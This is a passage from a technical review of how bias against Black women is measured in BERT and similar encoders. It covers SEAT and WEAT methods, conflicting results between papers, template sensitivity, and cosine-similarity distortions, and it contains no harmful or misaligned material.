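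The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for all these differences, but the differences vary greatly in size. Both patterns contain the same number of ones, so the gap between the two correlations depends only on how far the concept words lie from each group. One can therefore convert this gap into an average difference in rank among the 435 distances.

| Comparison | Concept | Fit with first group | Fit with second group | Average difference in rank |
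|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women's and White men's names | Female | 0.373 | 0.020 | about 96 places |
| Black women's and Black men's names | Female | 0.116 | 0.323 | about 56 places |
| "Black" and "White" in phrases about women | Female | 0.050 | 0.110 | about 16 places |
| Words for women and men after "Black" | Black person | 0.253 | 0.289 | about 10 places |

The phrase results amount to a shift of 2 to 4 per cent of the ranking. They can still be highly statistically significant because the sign test does not account for the size of each win. With 100 samples, a 67 to 33 split is enough for a two-sided p-value below 0.001.

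The samples also overlap heavily. The lists have only 13 names per group and 11 female words, so any two samples in the name tests share at least seven names from each group and nine female words. The phrase tests likewise reuse a few words in different templates. More samples would lower the p-value further without adding new evidence about BERT, so the p-values do not show that the result would hold with other words.

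The first phrase result may not be specific to women, since "White" could lie slightly closer than "Black" to female words in any sentence because of how the two words are used as colours or surnames. Repeating the test with phrases such as "white car" and "black car" would show whether it does.

### Principal components and the gender of Black names

In *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) looked for gender in BERT's vectors for names from Greenwald's list, 13 from each of the four groups. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies next most, and so on.

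For all 52 names together, the first component separated Black names from White names, except for a few Black men's names. The second separated White men's names from White women's, but Black men's and Black women's names overlapped near the middle. In separate analyses of each racial group, the first component cleanly separated men's names from women's for the White names, but neither of the first two components did so for the Black names.

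Jiang and Fellbaum then derived a gender direction from the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her" and compared it with the first component of each set of names. Its cosine similarity was 0.50 with the direction from White names and −0.03 with the direction from Black names. Unrelated directions in the 768-dimensional space of this version of BERT typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so −0.03 is about what one would expect by chance. Black men's names still lined up with the male pronouns, but Black women's names did not line up with the female ones. They interpret this as intersectional invisibility, since "she" in effect refers to White women.

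However, principal component analysis finds the direction in which the names vary most, which may not be gender. Among 26 Black names, the largest variation could come from frequency, the number of word pieces or a few unusual names. The paper's own plot shows that the first component of the Black names is not a gender direction, so its cosine of −0.03 with the pronouns is hardly surprising. This result shows that gender is not the main difference between these names in BERT, but BERT could still encode their gender in another direction. A better test would subtract the average vector of the men's names from that of the women's names, or train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and check the result on names left out of the calculation. The finding that Black women's names do not line up with female pronouns is stronger evidence, because it uses the same pronoun direction for every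 group.

### Erasure or poor vectors for rare names

The results of both studies could mean that BERT has learned to treat "female" as White, excluding Black women from the category. They could also mean that BERT has seen these names too rarely to learn much about them, as it would with any rare name.

Testing rare White names would help to separate the two explanations. Wolfe and Caliskan's list contains more than 1,100 White women's names that BERT splits into pieces. A researcher could match some of them to Black women's names on frequency and number of pieces, do the same for men's names, and run Lepori's check on each set. Rarity would be enough to explain the result if the rare White names failed too, but not if they passed and equally rare Black names failed.

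Without that experiment, the evidence that rarity explains the gap is mixed. The gap was much smaller for phrases, which contain only common words. This supports the rarity explanation, although the phrase tests used a different version of BERT and measured different words. But female words fitted Black men's names clearly better than Black women's names. If BERT simply knew too little about the names, the words should have fitted both groups about equally badly.

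Word frequency could also affect which names lie closest to female words. Wolfe and Caliskan cite work by Zhou and colleagues showing that frequency distorts the similarities between BERT's vectors. Female words such as "she" and "mother" are very common, and Black men's names appear far more often in BERT's training data than Black women's. Female words might therefore lie closer to Black men's names than to Black women's because the female words and the men's names are both common. White men's names are also more common than White women's, but White women's names may appear often enough for gender to outweigh frequency.

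Complete erasure looks unlikely. When An and Rudinger held race and the number of pieces fixed, gender affected how their model treated names in most comparisons. But their model had extra training on social situations and may have used gender information that the plain BERT vectors barely show.

The right fix depends on the explanation, since more text containing the names would help with rarity but could reinforce a bad association. For a Black woman whose name a search system handles badly, the effect may be the same whichever explanation is right. Rarity isn't neutral either, because it reflects whom people wrote about in the books and encyclopaedia articles that BERT learned from.

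### Whether a stated cue reaches the vector

Even when a phrase states the group outright, BERT doesn't always carry that information from one word to another. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They then trained a classifier to separate male words such as "king" from female words such as "queen" by their vectors, and it was about 92 per cent accurate. They applied this classifier to job titles in sentences such as "The woman is a director", counting a title as correct if the classifier assigned it the subject's gender.

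Dutch has neutral job titles, which were historically male, and female forms with their own endings. For women in jobs held mostly by men, neutral titles were encoded as female only 9 per cent of the time, even though the sentence said the person was a woman. Titles with a female ending were encoded as female 83 per cent of the time. The form of the title influenced its vector far more than the subject of the sentence did.

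The experiment covers gender but not race, and the model was trained on 26 million words, less than 1 per cent of English BERT's training data. Klein and colleagues note that their classifier cannot separate the effect of a female ending from that of a stereotype about the job. A job title's vector may also lack the subject's gender even if the model has encoded it, because the information could be in the vector for "woman". A researcher who puts "Black woman" into a sentence and measures the vector of another word, or of "woman" alone, therefore cannot assume that the vector reflects both race and gender.

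### Checks to run before a bias test

Lepori removed Diamond, Precious, Kenya and Ebony from the list of Black women's names because they have other meanings, but kept Marquis on the Black men's list and Tanner on the White men's, though both are also ordinary words. Some names also bring one famous person to mind. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that language models continue "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names. Aaliyah, which Lepori kept, could cause a similar problem because a well-known singer had that name.

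Next, the researcher should run the tokeniser on every name, look up how often each occurs in the training text or a close substitute, and match the four groups on tokenisation and frequency. BERT's tokeniser keeps so few Black women's names whole that the practical way to match the groups is to choose rarer names for the other three. Where records of parents' education exist, the researcher should match the groups on that too.

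The model must then pass a basic test of whether it associates each group's names with the right race and gender. Female words should lie closer to Black women's names than to Black men's, and closer to White women's names than to White men's. Words for Black people should lie closer to Black names than to White names, for both men and women. The same tests work for phrases, and they should use the same vector as the bias test, whether that vector represents one word or the whole sentence.

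A failed gender check for Black names is especially serious in an intersectional test. If BERT doesn't distinguish Black women's names from Black men's, the two groups will get nearly the same average score, and the interaction will roughly equal the gender gap among White names with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, where White men scored 0.10 and White women 0.08, the interaction would be about +0.02. A researcher might then report that Black women fare better than race and gender separately predict, even though BERT had not encoded their names as women's names.

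## Running template tests on sentences and on single words

A static embedding has one fixed vector for each name. BERT computes vectors from the text it is given, so a researcher must choose what text to put around a name and which of the resulting vectors to keep. May and colleagues (2019) used very short sentences and kept one vector for the whole sentence, and many later papers did the same. Later that year, Tan and Celis used the same sentences but also tested the vector of the name itself. The two papers report opposite results for what should be the same model.

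### How the Sentence Encoder Association Test works

SEAT replaces each word in a WEAT with a set of sentences built from templates. May and colleagues call the templates "semantically bleached", because they are meant to say almost nothing apart from the word in the gap. The aim is to measure what the encoder associates with a name, rather than with the settings in which the name tends to appear. The *Supplementary Materials for* *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* show how this works for the angry Black woman test:

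1. Put each name into eight templates, such as "This is Emily", "Emily is here" and "The person's name is Emily". With 15 names per group, this gives 120 sentences about White women and 120 about Black women.
2. Put each adjective into three templates: "This is loud", "That is loud" and "They are loud". With 18 adjectives on each side, this gives 54 sentences for the stereotype and 54 for its opposite.
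3. Encode every sentence and keep one vector for each. For BERT, this is the top layer's vector for the CLS marker.
4. Score each name sentence by its average cosine similarity to the opposite sentences minus its average similarity to the stereotype sentences.
5. Calculate *d* from the 240 scores. A positive *d* means that Black women's names lie closer to the stereotype than White women's names do.

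The p-value comes from splitting the name sentences into two halves at random. There are too many possible splits to try them all, so May and colleagues draw 99,999 and add one to the count of splits whose result equals or exceeds that of the real split. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.00001. The test is one-sided and checks only whether the stereotype is stronger than chance would allow, so a negative *d* can never be significant, however large it is.

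Running many tests produces some significant results by chance, so May and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.01 divided by the number of tests, the next at most 0.01 divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails. Their results chart covers 46 tests on 14 model versions, or 644 combinations, so the first threshold is about 0.000016, just above the smallest p-value the sampling can produce.

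The random splits treat every sentence as independent evidence, even though eight sentences about Lakisha all test the same name, so results look more certain than they are. Before the correction, *d* has to reach roughly 0.85 to be significant at 0.01 with 15 names a side, but only 0.30 with 120 sentences a side built from the same names. For ELMo, a *d* of 0.53 for single names was not significant, but a *d* of 0.52 for sentences was. May and colleagues observe that sentence tests give more significant results and word tests give larger effects, and the number of items probably explains much of this. Splitting by name, so that each name's eight sentences stay together, would avoid the problem.

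### The angry Black woman test on seven encoders

The White women's names in this test include Allison, Emily, Molly and Claire. The Black women's names include Lakisha, Shanice, Imani and Aaliyah, as well as Ebony and Precious, which are also ordinary words. The stereotype adjectives include "loud", "angry", "argumentative", "nagging", "emasculating" and "sassy". The first author chose their opposites using an online thesaurus, by a method the supplement calls ad hoc. These include "quiet", "calm" and "friendly", but also unflattering words such as "servile", "passive" and "submissive".

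May and colleagues ran the test on seven encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent and GenSen, two older sentence encoders, process text one word at a time, and their training included judging whether one sentence follows from another. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder averages vectors for words and word pairs before processing them further. The others are ELMo, GPT and the large version of BERT.

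| Encoder | Single names | Sentences | Significance of the sentence result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 1.10 | 0.62 | Significant after correction |
| InferSent | 1.18 | 0.98 | Significant after correction |
| GenSen | 1.57 | 1.05 | Significant after correction |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | −0.39 | −0.19 | Not significant |
| ELMo | 0.53 | 0.52 | Significant only before correction |
| GPT | 0.08 | −0.07 | Not significant |
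| BERT-large | −0.32 | −0.17 | Not significant |

The older encoders thus link Black women's names to the stereotype, while GPT and BERT appear not to. May and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because SEAT can provide evidence of bias but not of its absence. They also found that p-values varied implausibly between closely related tests. They see no reason to expect models trained on ordinary text, without any effort to control bias, to be free of it.

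The positive results are also less specific to the stereotype than the test's name suggests, because most of the stereotype adjectives are unpleasant and most of their opposites are pleasant. An encoder that places Black names closer to unpleasant words in general would get a positive score even if it did not associate them with anger in particular. The three encoders whose results stayed significant after the correction also place White names closer than Black names to pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", with similar effect sizes. For sentences, *d* on the pleasantness and stereotype tests was 0.52 and 0.62 for the GloVe average, 1.07 and 0.98 for InferSent, and 0.97 and 1.05 for GenSen. The comparison is rough because the pleasantness test pools men's and women's names. A better design would use stereotype words and opposites that are equally unpleasant, such as "loud" against "timid".

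### The double bind

May and colleagues also tested a stereotype about women at work that Heilman and colleagues had studied in experiments. In those experiments, people judged women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job less likable than similar men. When it was unclear whether a woman had succeeded, they judged her less competent than a similar man.

The SEAT version puts men's and women's names into "___ is an engineer with superior technical skills" and measures how close the resulting sentences are to "The engineer is likable" and similar sentences. A second test drops the mention of skills and measures association with competence instead of likability. Both tests also have versions with single words and with bleached templates. BERT-large linked men's names to competence in the engineer sentences, with a *d* of 1.17, but the result was not significant after the correction.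 The only results that remained significant were for competence in the bleached templates, with the GloVe average and GenSen. These two encoders may therefore associate women with incompetence in general, but that is different from the double bind, which depends on whether the woman has succeeded.

These tests provide little evidence about bias against Black women. The women's names are Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna, and the men's include John and Greg, so the lists have the same weakness as the earlier career test. Tan and Celis also used the competence and likability words to test for racial bias. In sentences, White names were closer than Black names to words for competence, with a *d* of 1.19 in BERT-base, the smaller version, and 1.05 in BERT-large. These lists mix men's and women's names, so the results measure only racial bias.

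### Taking the vector of the name

Tan and Celis suspected that tests on sentence vectors miss some bias, because those vectors also reflect the template's other words. They therefore repeated the tests with the name's token vector. In "This is Shanice", for example, they used BERT's top-layer vector for "Shanice" instead of the one for CLS. The name's vector still depends on its context but does not have to represent the whole sentence.

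When BERT splits a name into pieces, the vector of the first piece represents the whole name. This affects the groups unequally, since BERT splits most Black women's names and keeps many White men's names whole. Five of the fifteen Black women's names in the stereotype test begin with "La", so some of them may share a first piece. Self-attention mixes information from the rest of the name into the first piece's vector, but how much is unknown. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces would be a simple way to check whether using only the first one changes the results.

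Testing only token vectors or only sentence vectors misses some significant results. Tan and Celis count 93 cases in which a contextual model gave a significant result with at least one of the two. The result was significant only with the token vector in 34 cases, only with the sentence vector in 24, and with both in 35.

Five new tests, labelled I1 to I5, cover race and gender together by comparing pairs of groups on pleasant and unpleasant words. The Black names and the White women's names come from Sweeney's list, and the White men's names come from Caliskan and colleagues' tests. In the table, a positive *d* means the first group's names lie closer to the pleasant words.

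| Test | Comparison | BERT-base, sentence | BERT-large, sentence | BERT-base, token | BERT-large, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | White women and Black women | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| I2 | Black men and Black women | 0.89 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| I3 | White men and Black men | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| I4 | White men and White women | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.59 | 0.50 |
| I5 | White men and Black women | 1.48 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

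For sentence vectors, the combined contrast between White men and Black women is the largest in both versions of BERT. This contrast and the contrast by race among men are significant in both versions, but the contrast by gender among White names is significant in neither. Tan and Celis conclude that Black women suffer more bias than either race or gender alone produces, and that race matters more than gender. Across all their models and types of vector, they found nine significant results for race among men and two for gender among White names.

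BERT-base's token vectors do not fit this pattern. White men's names are only moderately closer to pleasant words than Black women's names are (0.42), but much closer than Black men's (0.85). In the other rows, women's names are closer to pleasant words than men's among both White and Black names, so for Black women's names the gender effect partly offsets the race effect. Tan and Celis note that none of their negative effects was significant, but that follows from the one-sided test and does not mean the effects are small.

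### What the five tests show about compound bias

The results support the claim that BERT's sentence vectors place Black women's names further from pleasant words than White men's names. The support is weaker for token vectors, because the combined contrast is significant in BERT-base but not in BERT-large.

A large combined contrast does not show an interaction, and the published *d* values cannot be subtracted as they stand. They do allow a rough estimate, however. When two groups are the same size, the variance of all their scores equals the average variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap between them. It follows that *d* can be converted into a gap measured in within-group standard deviations:

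$$g = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 - d^2/4}}$$

If scores vary by about the same amount within each of the four groups, these gaps share a unit and can be subtracted. For BERT-base's sentence vectors, the race gap is 1.07 among men and 1.83 among women, for an interaction of about −0.8. The gender gaps, 0.14 among White names and 0.99 among Black names, give nearly the same figure. On this estimate, Black women's names are further from pleasant words than they would be if the separate effects of race and gender simply added together.

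For the same model's token vectors, the estimate is about −0.2 with either calculation, so the effects of race and gender are nearly additive. Whether BERT-base shows a sizeable intersectional effect therefore depends on which vectors a researcher uses. Even the −0.8 estimate may not reflect a stereotype, because Tan and Celis did not match the names on frequency or number of word pieces.

None of the five tests can detect an emergent stereotype, because pleasantness is not a trait particular to any group. Tan and Celis also ran the angry Black woman test, which looks more promising. BERT-base scored 1.62 with sentence vectors and 1.34 with token vectors. But the test's results closely follow those of test I1, which compares White and Black women on general pleasantness and also takes its names from Sweeney's list.

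| BERT version and vector | Angry Black woman adjectives | Pleasant and unpleasant words (I1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, single names | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Base, sentence | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Base, token | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Large, single names | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| Large, sentence | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large, token | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The stereotype scores are somewhat higher in almost every row, so the adjectives may add to the effect. But most of the effect could come from BERT placing Black women's names closer to unpleasant words of any kind.

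### Three zeros that cannot all be right

In the tables above, BERT-large's sentence results for I1, I2 and the angry Black woman test are all exactly 0.00. Rounding can produce one such score, but the zero for I1 conflicts with two other results. White women's names scored slightly higher than White men's (I4), and White men's scored far higher than Black women's (I5), so White women's names must also score far higher than Black women's. The I1 result shows no difference between them.

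The same conversion as before, applied to the other three tests, gives estimates for the missing values. The expected *d* is about 1.7 for White women against Black women and about 1.4 for Black men against Black women. For BERT-base, the same calculation gives 1.4 and 1.0, close to the published 1.35 and 0.89, so the method works reasonably well. The zeros are therefore probably errors, such as failed runs or placeholders, and are not good evidence that BERT-large is unbiased. A fourth zero, for BERT-large on the double bind for competence, may have the same cause.

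The zeros also affect Tan and Celis's conclusion that larger models show less bias, which they base on the share of tests with significant results. Their text gives a share of 0.48 for BERT-large and 0.33 for BERT-base, but their table has these figures the other way round. The table is right, because its separate shares for gender, race and the other categories add up to 0.48 for BERT-base. On the 21 intersectional tests, BERT-base has 15 significant results and BERT-large has 8. If the three zeros should have been significant, BERT-large would have 11, and the gap would shrink from seven to four.

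Counting significant results is a crude measure. One NeurIPS reviewer of Tan and Celis's paper objected to this measure and suggested paying more attention to effect sizes. Another asked what the intersectional results meant.

### Opposite results for the same model

Both papers ran the angry Black woman test on the large version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. Tan and Celis used May and colleagues' code and word lists, so the two papers' results for single names and for sentences should match. They do for GloVe and ELMo, but not for BERT.

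| Test and input | May and colleagues, BERT-large | Tan and Celis, BERT-large | Tan and Celis, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Black woman, single names | −0.32 | 1.69 | 1.23 |
| Angry Black woman, sentences | −0.17 | 0.00 | 1.62 |
| White and Black names on pleasantness, single names | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| White and Black names on pleasantness, sentences | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Flowers and insects on pleasantness, single words | 0.22 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

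For single names, one paper finds a slight reversal of the stereotype, while the other finds the stereotype near its maximum strength. Chance cannot explain this difference, because a trained BERT model gives the same vector every time it processes the same input. The papers also disagree on tests unrelated to Black women. They even report opposite results for the flowers and insects test, which is usually used to check that the method works.

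Since the GloVe and ELMo scores agree, the word lists and the arithmetic are unlikely to be the cause. The difference probably arises when the software turns text into BERT vectors. The GPT results are consistent with this, since the score for single names was 0.08 in the first paper and −0.79 in the second. Tan and Celis mention that they ran GPT with Hugging Face's software rather than jiant, the toolkit May and colleagues used.

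The explanation for BERT is less obvious. May, Wang and colleagues ran BERT through the pytorch-pretrained-bert library, according to the instructions for their *sent-bias* code. That library was an early release of Hugging Face's own, so the two teams may have used nearly the same software with different settings. One team's tokeniser may have converted the names to lower case before passing them to a model trained on capitals, which would change how it split the names. Alternatively, one team may have left out the separator marker at the end of the text, or mistakenly left on dropout, a training feature that randomly switches off parts of the network. Neither team's written documentation gives these settings, so the cause remains unknown.

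Until someone reproduces both sets of scores, neither paper alone is good evidence of whether BERT-large has the angry Black woman stereotype. Citing May and colleagues to claim that BERT lacks the stereotype is also a problem because they explicitly warn against that reading.

### Later runs of the angry Black woman test

Researchers who develop debiasing methods often run SEAT on a model before and after treatment, and their "before" scores serve as reruns. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested BERT-base and three other models. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) tested a wider set of models and recalculated each score on many resamples of the data to get a margin of error. Both papers report two versions of the angry Black woman test, apparently one with names and one with group terms such as "Black women". The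 table shows sentence results alongside the scores from the two 2019 papers.

| Model | Paper | Names | Group terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Tan and Celis | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| BERT-base | Meade and colleagues | −0.08 | 0.69 |
| BERT-base | Drechsel and Herbold | 0.53 ± 0.78 | 0.50 ± 0.23 |
| BERT-large | May and colleagues | −0.17 | not in the main paper |
| BERT-large | Tan and Celis | 0.00 (probably an error) | 0.97 |
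| BERT-large | Drechsel and Herbold | −0.45 ± 0.38 | 1.05 ± 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | Meade and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | Drechsel and Herbold | −0.04 ± 0.32 | 0.28 ± 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | Tan and Celis (117M version) | −0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | Meade and colleagues | 1.06 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 | Drechsel and Herbold | 0.82 ± 0.67 | −0.14 ± 0.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Drechsel and Herbold | 0.57 ± 0.21 | 0.21 ± 0.17 |

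The scores for names range from −0.08 to 1.62 for BERT-base and from −0.70 to 1.06 for GPT-2. Differences in method explain some of this variation. Meade and colleagues used the version of BERT that ignores capitals, while Tan and Celis used the one that keeps them. Meade and colleagues also averaged the token vectors when they applied two of the debiasing methods. If they did the same for SEAT instead of using the CLS vector, that is another difference. These seemingly minor choices determine whether the model appears to have the stereotype.

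For BERT, the group terms are much more consistent. The three scores for BERT-base lie between 0.42 and 0.69, and the two for BERT-large are 0.97 and 1.05. By these scores, both versions link "Black women" more closely than "White women" to the stereotype. May and colleagues found significant results more often with names, but on BERT the results for group terms have been easier to reproduce. GPT-2's scores for group terms, however, differ in sign.

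The later runs do not settle the 2019 papers' dispute about BERT-large. Drechsel and Herbold found a negative score for names and the angry Black woman stereotype, which is closer to May and colleagues' result than to Tan and Celis's. For White and Black names and pleasantness, however, they found a *d* of 0.59, with a margin of 0.18. That contradicts May and colleagues' 0.05 and supports Tan and Celis's finding of a racial bias, although it is well below their 1.04.

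Efforts to remove bias can also raise bias scores. Meade and colleagues gave BERT-base extra training with more dropout, which slightly reduced its average score across seven race tests, from 0.62 to 0.55. But its score on the version of the angry Black woman test that uses names rose from −0.08 to 0.42 and became statistically significant.

LLaMA-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, is the newest model in these comparisons. Its score for names is clearly positive, but it was built to generate text, not sentence vectors. No one appears to have published results of the angry Black woman test, or of Tan and Celis's five tests, for a sentence encoder released between 2024 and 2026.

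## Why template tests give unstable answers

Unknown software settings probably explain the conflicting scores for BERT-large, but template tests also give conflicting results within a single study. A result can change when a researcher swaps one list of pleasant words for another, puts a verb in the past tense or takes the vector from a different layer. Some of these choices make an encoder appear biased, and others hide bias.

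### Word lists that do not form one concept

SEAT assumes that the encoder represents the words in each list as examples of a single idea, such as "science" or "pleasant". May and colleagues could check this by comparing some of the tests they took from Caliskan and colleagues. One test measures whether mathematics words are closer to male terms than arts words are, and another does the same for science words. The two tests should give similar p-values because their lists are the same length and they measure much the same stereotype.

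| Encoder (sentence version) | p for mathematics and arts | p for science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT-large | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

BERT appears to have the stereotype only for mathematics, while GenSen and GPT appear to have it only for science. If the stereotype were simply weaker for one subject, all three encoders would differ in the same direction.

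ELMo's results are even stranger in three tests that compare White and Black names on pleasantness. The first test has 32 names per group and 25 words in each of the pleasant and unpleasant lists, the second has 16 names and 25 words, and the third has 16 names and 8 words. Shorter lists give weaker evidence, so the p-values should rise from test to test. For sentences encoded with GloVe, they rose from 0.00001 in the first two tests to 0.01 in the third. ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. Because the test is one-sided, the p-value of 1 means that ELMo placed the Black names clearly closer to the pleasant words, while the p-value of 0.0001 appears to show a strong bias in the opposite direction.

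May and colleagues conclude that the words in a list do not form a coherent concept for these encoders, so a result may not hold for other words with the same meaning. However, p-values exaggerate the disagreement between tests. With eight words a side, as in the mathematics and science tests, the choice of words alone typically moves *d* by about 0.5, so two tests of the same stereotype can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Putting each word into several templates also makes both results look more certain than eight words a side can justify.

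A researcher can check whether a list gives stable results by splitting it randomly in half and running the test on each half. It also helps to report more than *d*. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) proposes reporting three levels: the usual comparison of two groups, a separate effect size for each group, and the similarity of each group to each set of attribute words. A large *d* between White men and Black women could mean that Black women's names lie near unpleasant words or that White men's names lie unusually near pleasant ones, and only the second and third levels distinguish these cases.

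### Templates that carry meaning of their own

May and colleagues suspected that their templates carried more meaning than they had intended. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote templates from earlier bias studies to find out how much wording matters. They changed tenses, switched between active and passive voice, and replaced words with synonyms. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which versions to keep. They tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on four tasks.

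In the first task, the model classified sentences as positive or negative, and a significance test compared its scores for male and female versions of each template. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the test result. Nine removed a significant difference, three introduced one and one reversed its direction. In the second task, the model classified whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct label was always "neutral". With the original template, the model predicted "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male words. When the template was reworded in the passive, it predicted "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

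The largest changes came from a fill-in-the-blank measure, which counts how many traits the model associates more with male words than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is [trait]" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "___ was [trait]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "___ can be described as [trait]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

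Changing the template's tense switches the model from linking most traits to women to linking most to men. But positive and negative traits shift together. The gap between them is 0.6 points with the original template, −4.4 in the past tense and 3.4 with "can be described as". SEAT subtracts one set of attributes from the other, so a shift that affects all traits equally would largely cancel out. SEAT scores may therefore vary less than these percentages, although the gap still changes sign.

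Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made similar changes to two benchmarks and tested more models. One benchmark, Winogender, has 720 sentences, including one in which an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time in future. It measures how often a model's answer about whom the pronoun refers to changes when "he" becomes "she". For the largest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the rate was 15.4 per cent. It rose to 25.5 per cent when the researchers added an irrelevant description of the person in the named occupation, as in "the engineer, who was cruel". A higher rate on this benchmark means more bias, although the paper's text calls the change a fall in bias.

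The other benchmark, BiasNLI, tests whether a model infers "The man bought a bagel" from "The doctor bought a bagel". The score is the share of pairs the model correctly labels "neutral". Negating both sentences lowered the score of a model built on ELMo from 41.6 to 13.4 per cent and raised RoBERTa's from 15.3 to 20.0, so the ELMo model went from looking less biased than RoBERTa to looking more biased. Negation is hard for language models in general, so some of the new "bias" is probably misunderstanding. Selvam and colleagues make this point about all such benchmarks, which count any error that changes with the pronoun as bias.

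Researchers can replace templates with sentences that people wrote for other purposes. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, shortened descriptions of occupations from Wikipedia and measured how likely four versions of GPT-2 were to continue with "he" or "she". They did the same with 17 templates from earlier work, such as "The ___ said that". By one measure, the distance between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.105 to 0.141 with the templates and 0.030 to 0.045 with the Wikipedia sentences.

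Much of the gap in the templates was unrelated to occupation, since between 56 and 77 per cent of it remained when the researchers replaced the job title with "person". All 17 templates favoured "he", by a factor of 1.5 for "cried because" and 4.0 for "drove because". A template score should therefore come with a baseline score for the same template with a neutral word in place of the job title. The Wikipedia sentences are not neutral either, because they describe the work as well as naming it, and Alnegheimish and colleagues decline to call either method more accurate. Guo and Caliskan's CEAT also uses natural sentences, but it compares vectors instead of predicted words.

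All three studies focus on gender, and none reruns SEAT. They show that small wording changes can alter bias measurements in models of BERT's generation, but they do not show how much such changes alter scores for Black women.

Wording still matters for newer models. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, five equivalent questions about each statement, and the answer changed at least once in 17.1 per cent of cases. Some of this variation comes from randomness in how the models generate answers. Three different wordings changed 10.5 per cent of answers on average, while asking the identical question three times changed 6.3 per cent in a smaller sample. BERT has no such randomness, so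 any difference in its score between two templates comes from the wording.

### Cosine similarity when all vectors share a large component

May and colleagues' other explanation was that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these encoders. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Adding (0, 0, 10) to both gives (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). The sum of products is now 100 and each length is √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. More generally, if two vectors of length 1 have cosine *c*, adding the same perpendicular component of length 10 to both changes it to

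$$c' = \frac{c + 100}{101}$$

Vectors that pointed in opposite directions now have a cosine of 0.98, so all cosines fall between 0.98 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1.

This alone does no harm to *d*, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor of 101 as the differences between cosines.

The shared component can distort association scores when it is larger in some vectors than in others. Suppose the third number reflects something irrelevant, such as how common a word is. Let a pleasant word be (1, 0, 10) and an unpleasant word (0, 1, 5). The names (1, 1, 10) and (1, 1, 5) are equally pleasant and unpleasant by their first two numbers, yet the first gets an association score of about 0.005 and the second about −0.005. If one group contained only names like the first and the other only names like the second, *d* would be 2, its maximum, although the groups differ only in how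 common their names are.

A few dimensions dominate BERT's vectors, and in the upper layers, which words look alike depends largely on one of them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of the 768 dimensions in a 12-layer BERT contributes to the average cosine similarity between random tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11, a single dimension contributed 88 per cent. When they removed it, the similarities calculated from the other 767 explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in the original ones. The same test gave 21 per cent for layer 12, the last layer, and 98.7 per cent for GloVe.

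Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text across the models they studied. SEAT's templates end in full stops, and its BERT vector comes from the CLS marker in first position, so these dimensions may affect SEAT especially strongly. However, Timkey and van Schijndel used long stretches of Wikipedia and did not examine short templates.

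Their preferred remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought similarities between words closer to human judgements in all but BERT's early layers. Comparing vectors by the rank order of their entries also helps, because an extreme value then counts for no more than the top rank. Lepori's tests used rank correlations, so they avoid the worst of this problem.

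In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured how a correction called whitening changes bias results. Whitening subtracts the average vector and then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. It reduced the average cosine between random pairs of BERT vectors from 0.82 to 0.002. The table gives some of the effect sizes for BERT-base, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

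| Test on BERT-base | *d* before whitening | *d* after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 0.34 | 1.11* |
| White and Black names, pleasantness (32 names a side) | 0.55* | −0.30 |
| White and Black names, pleasantness (16 names, 25 words) | 1.19* | 0.31 |
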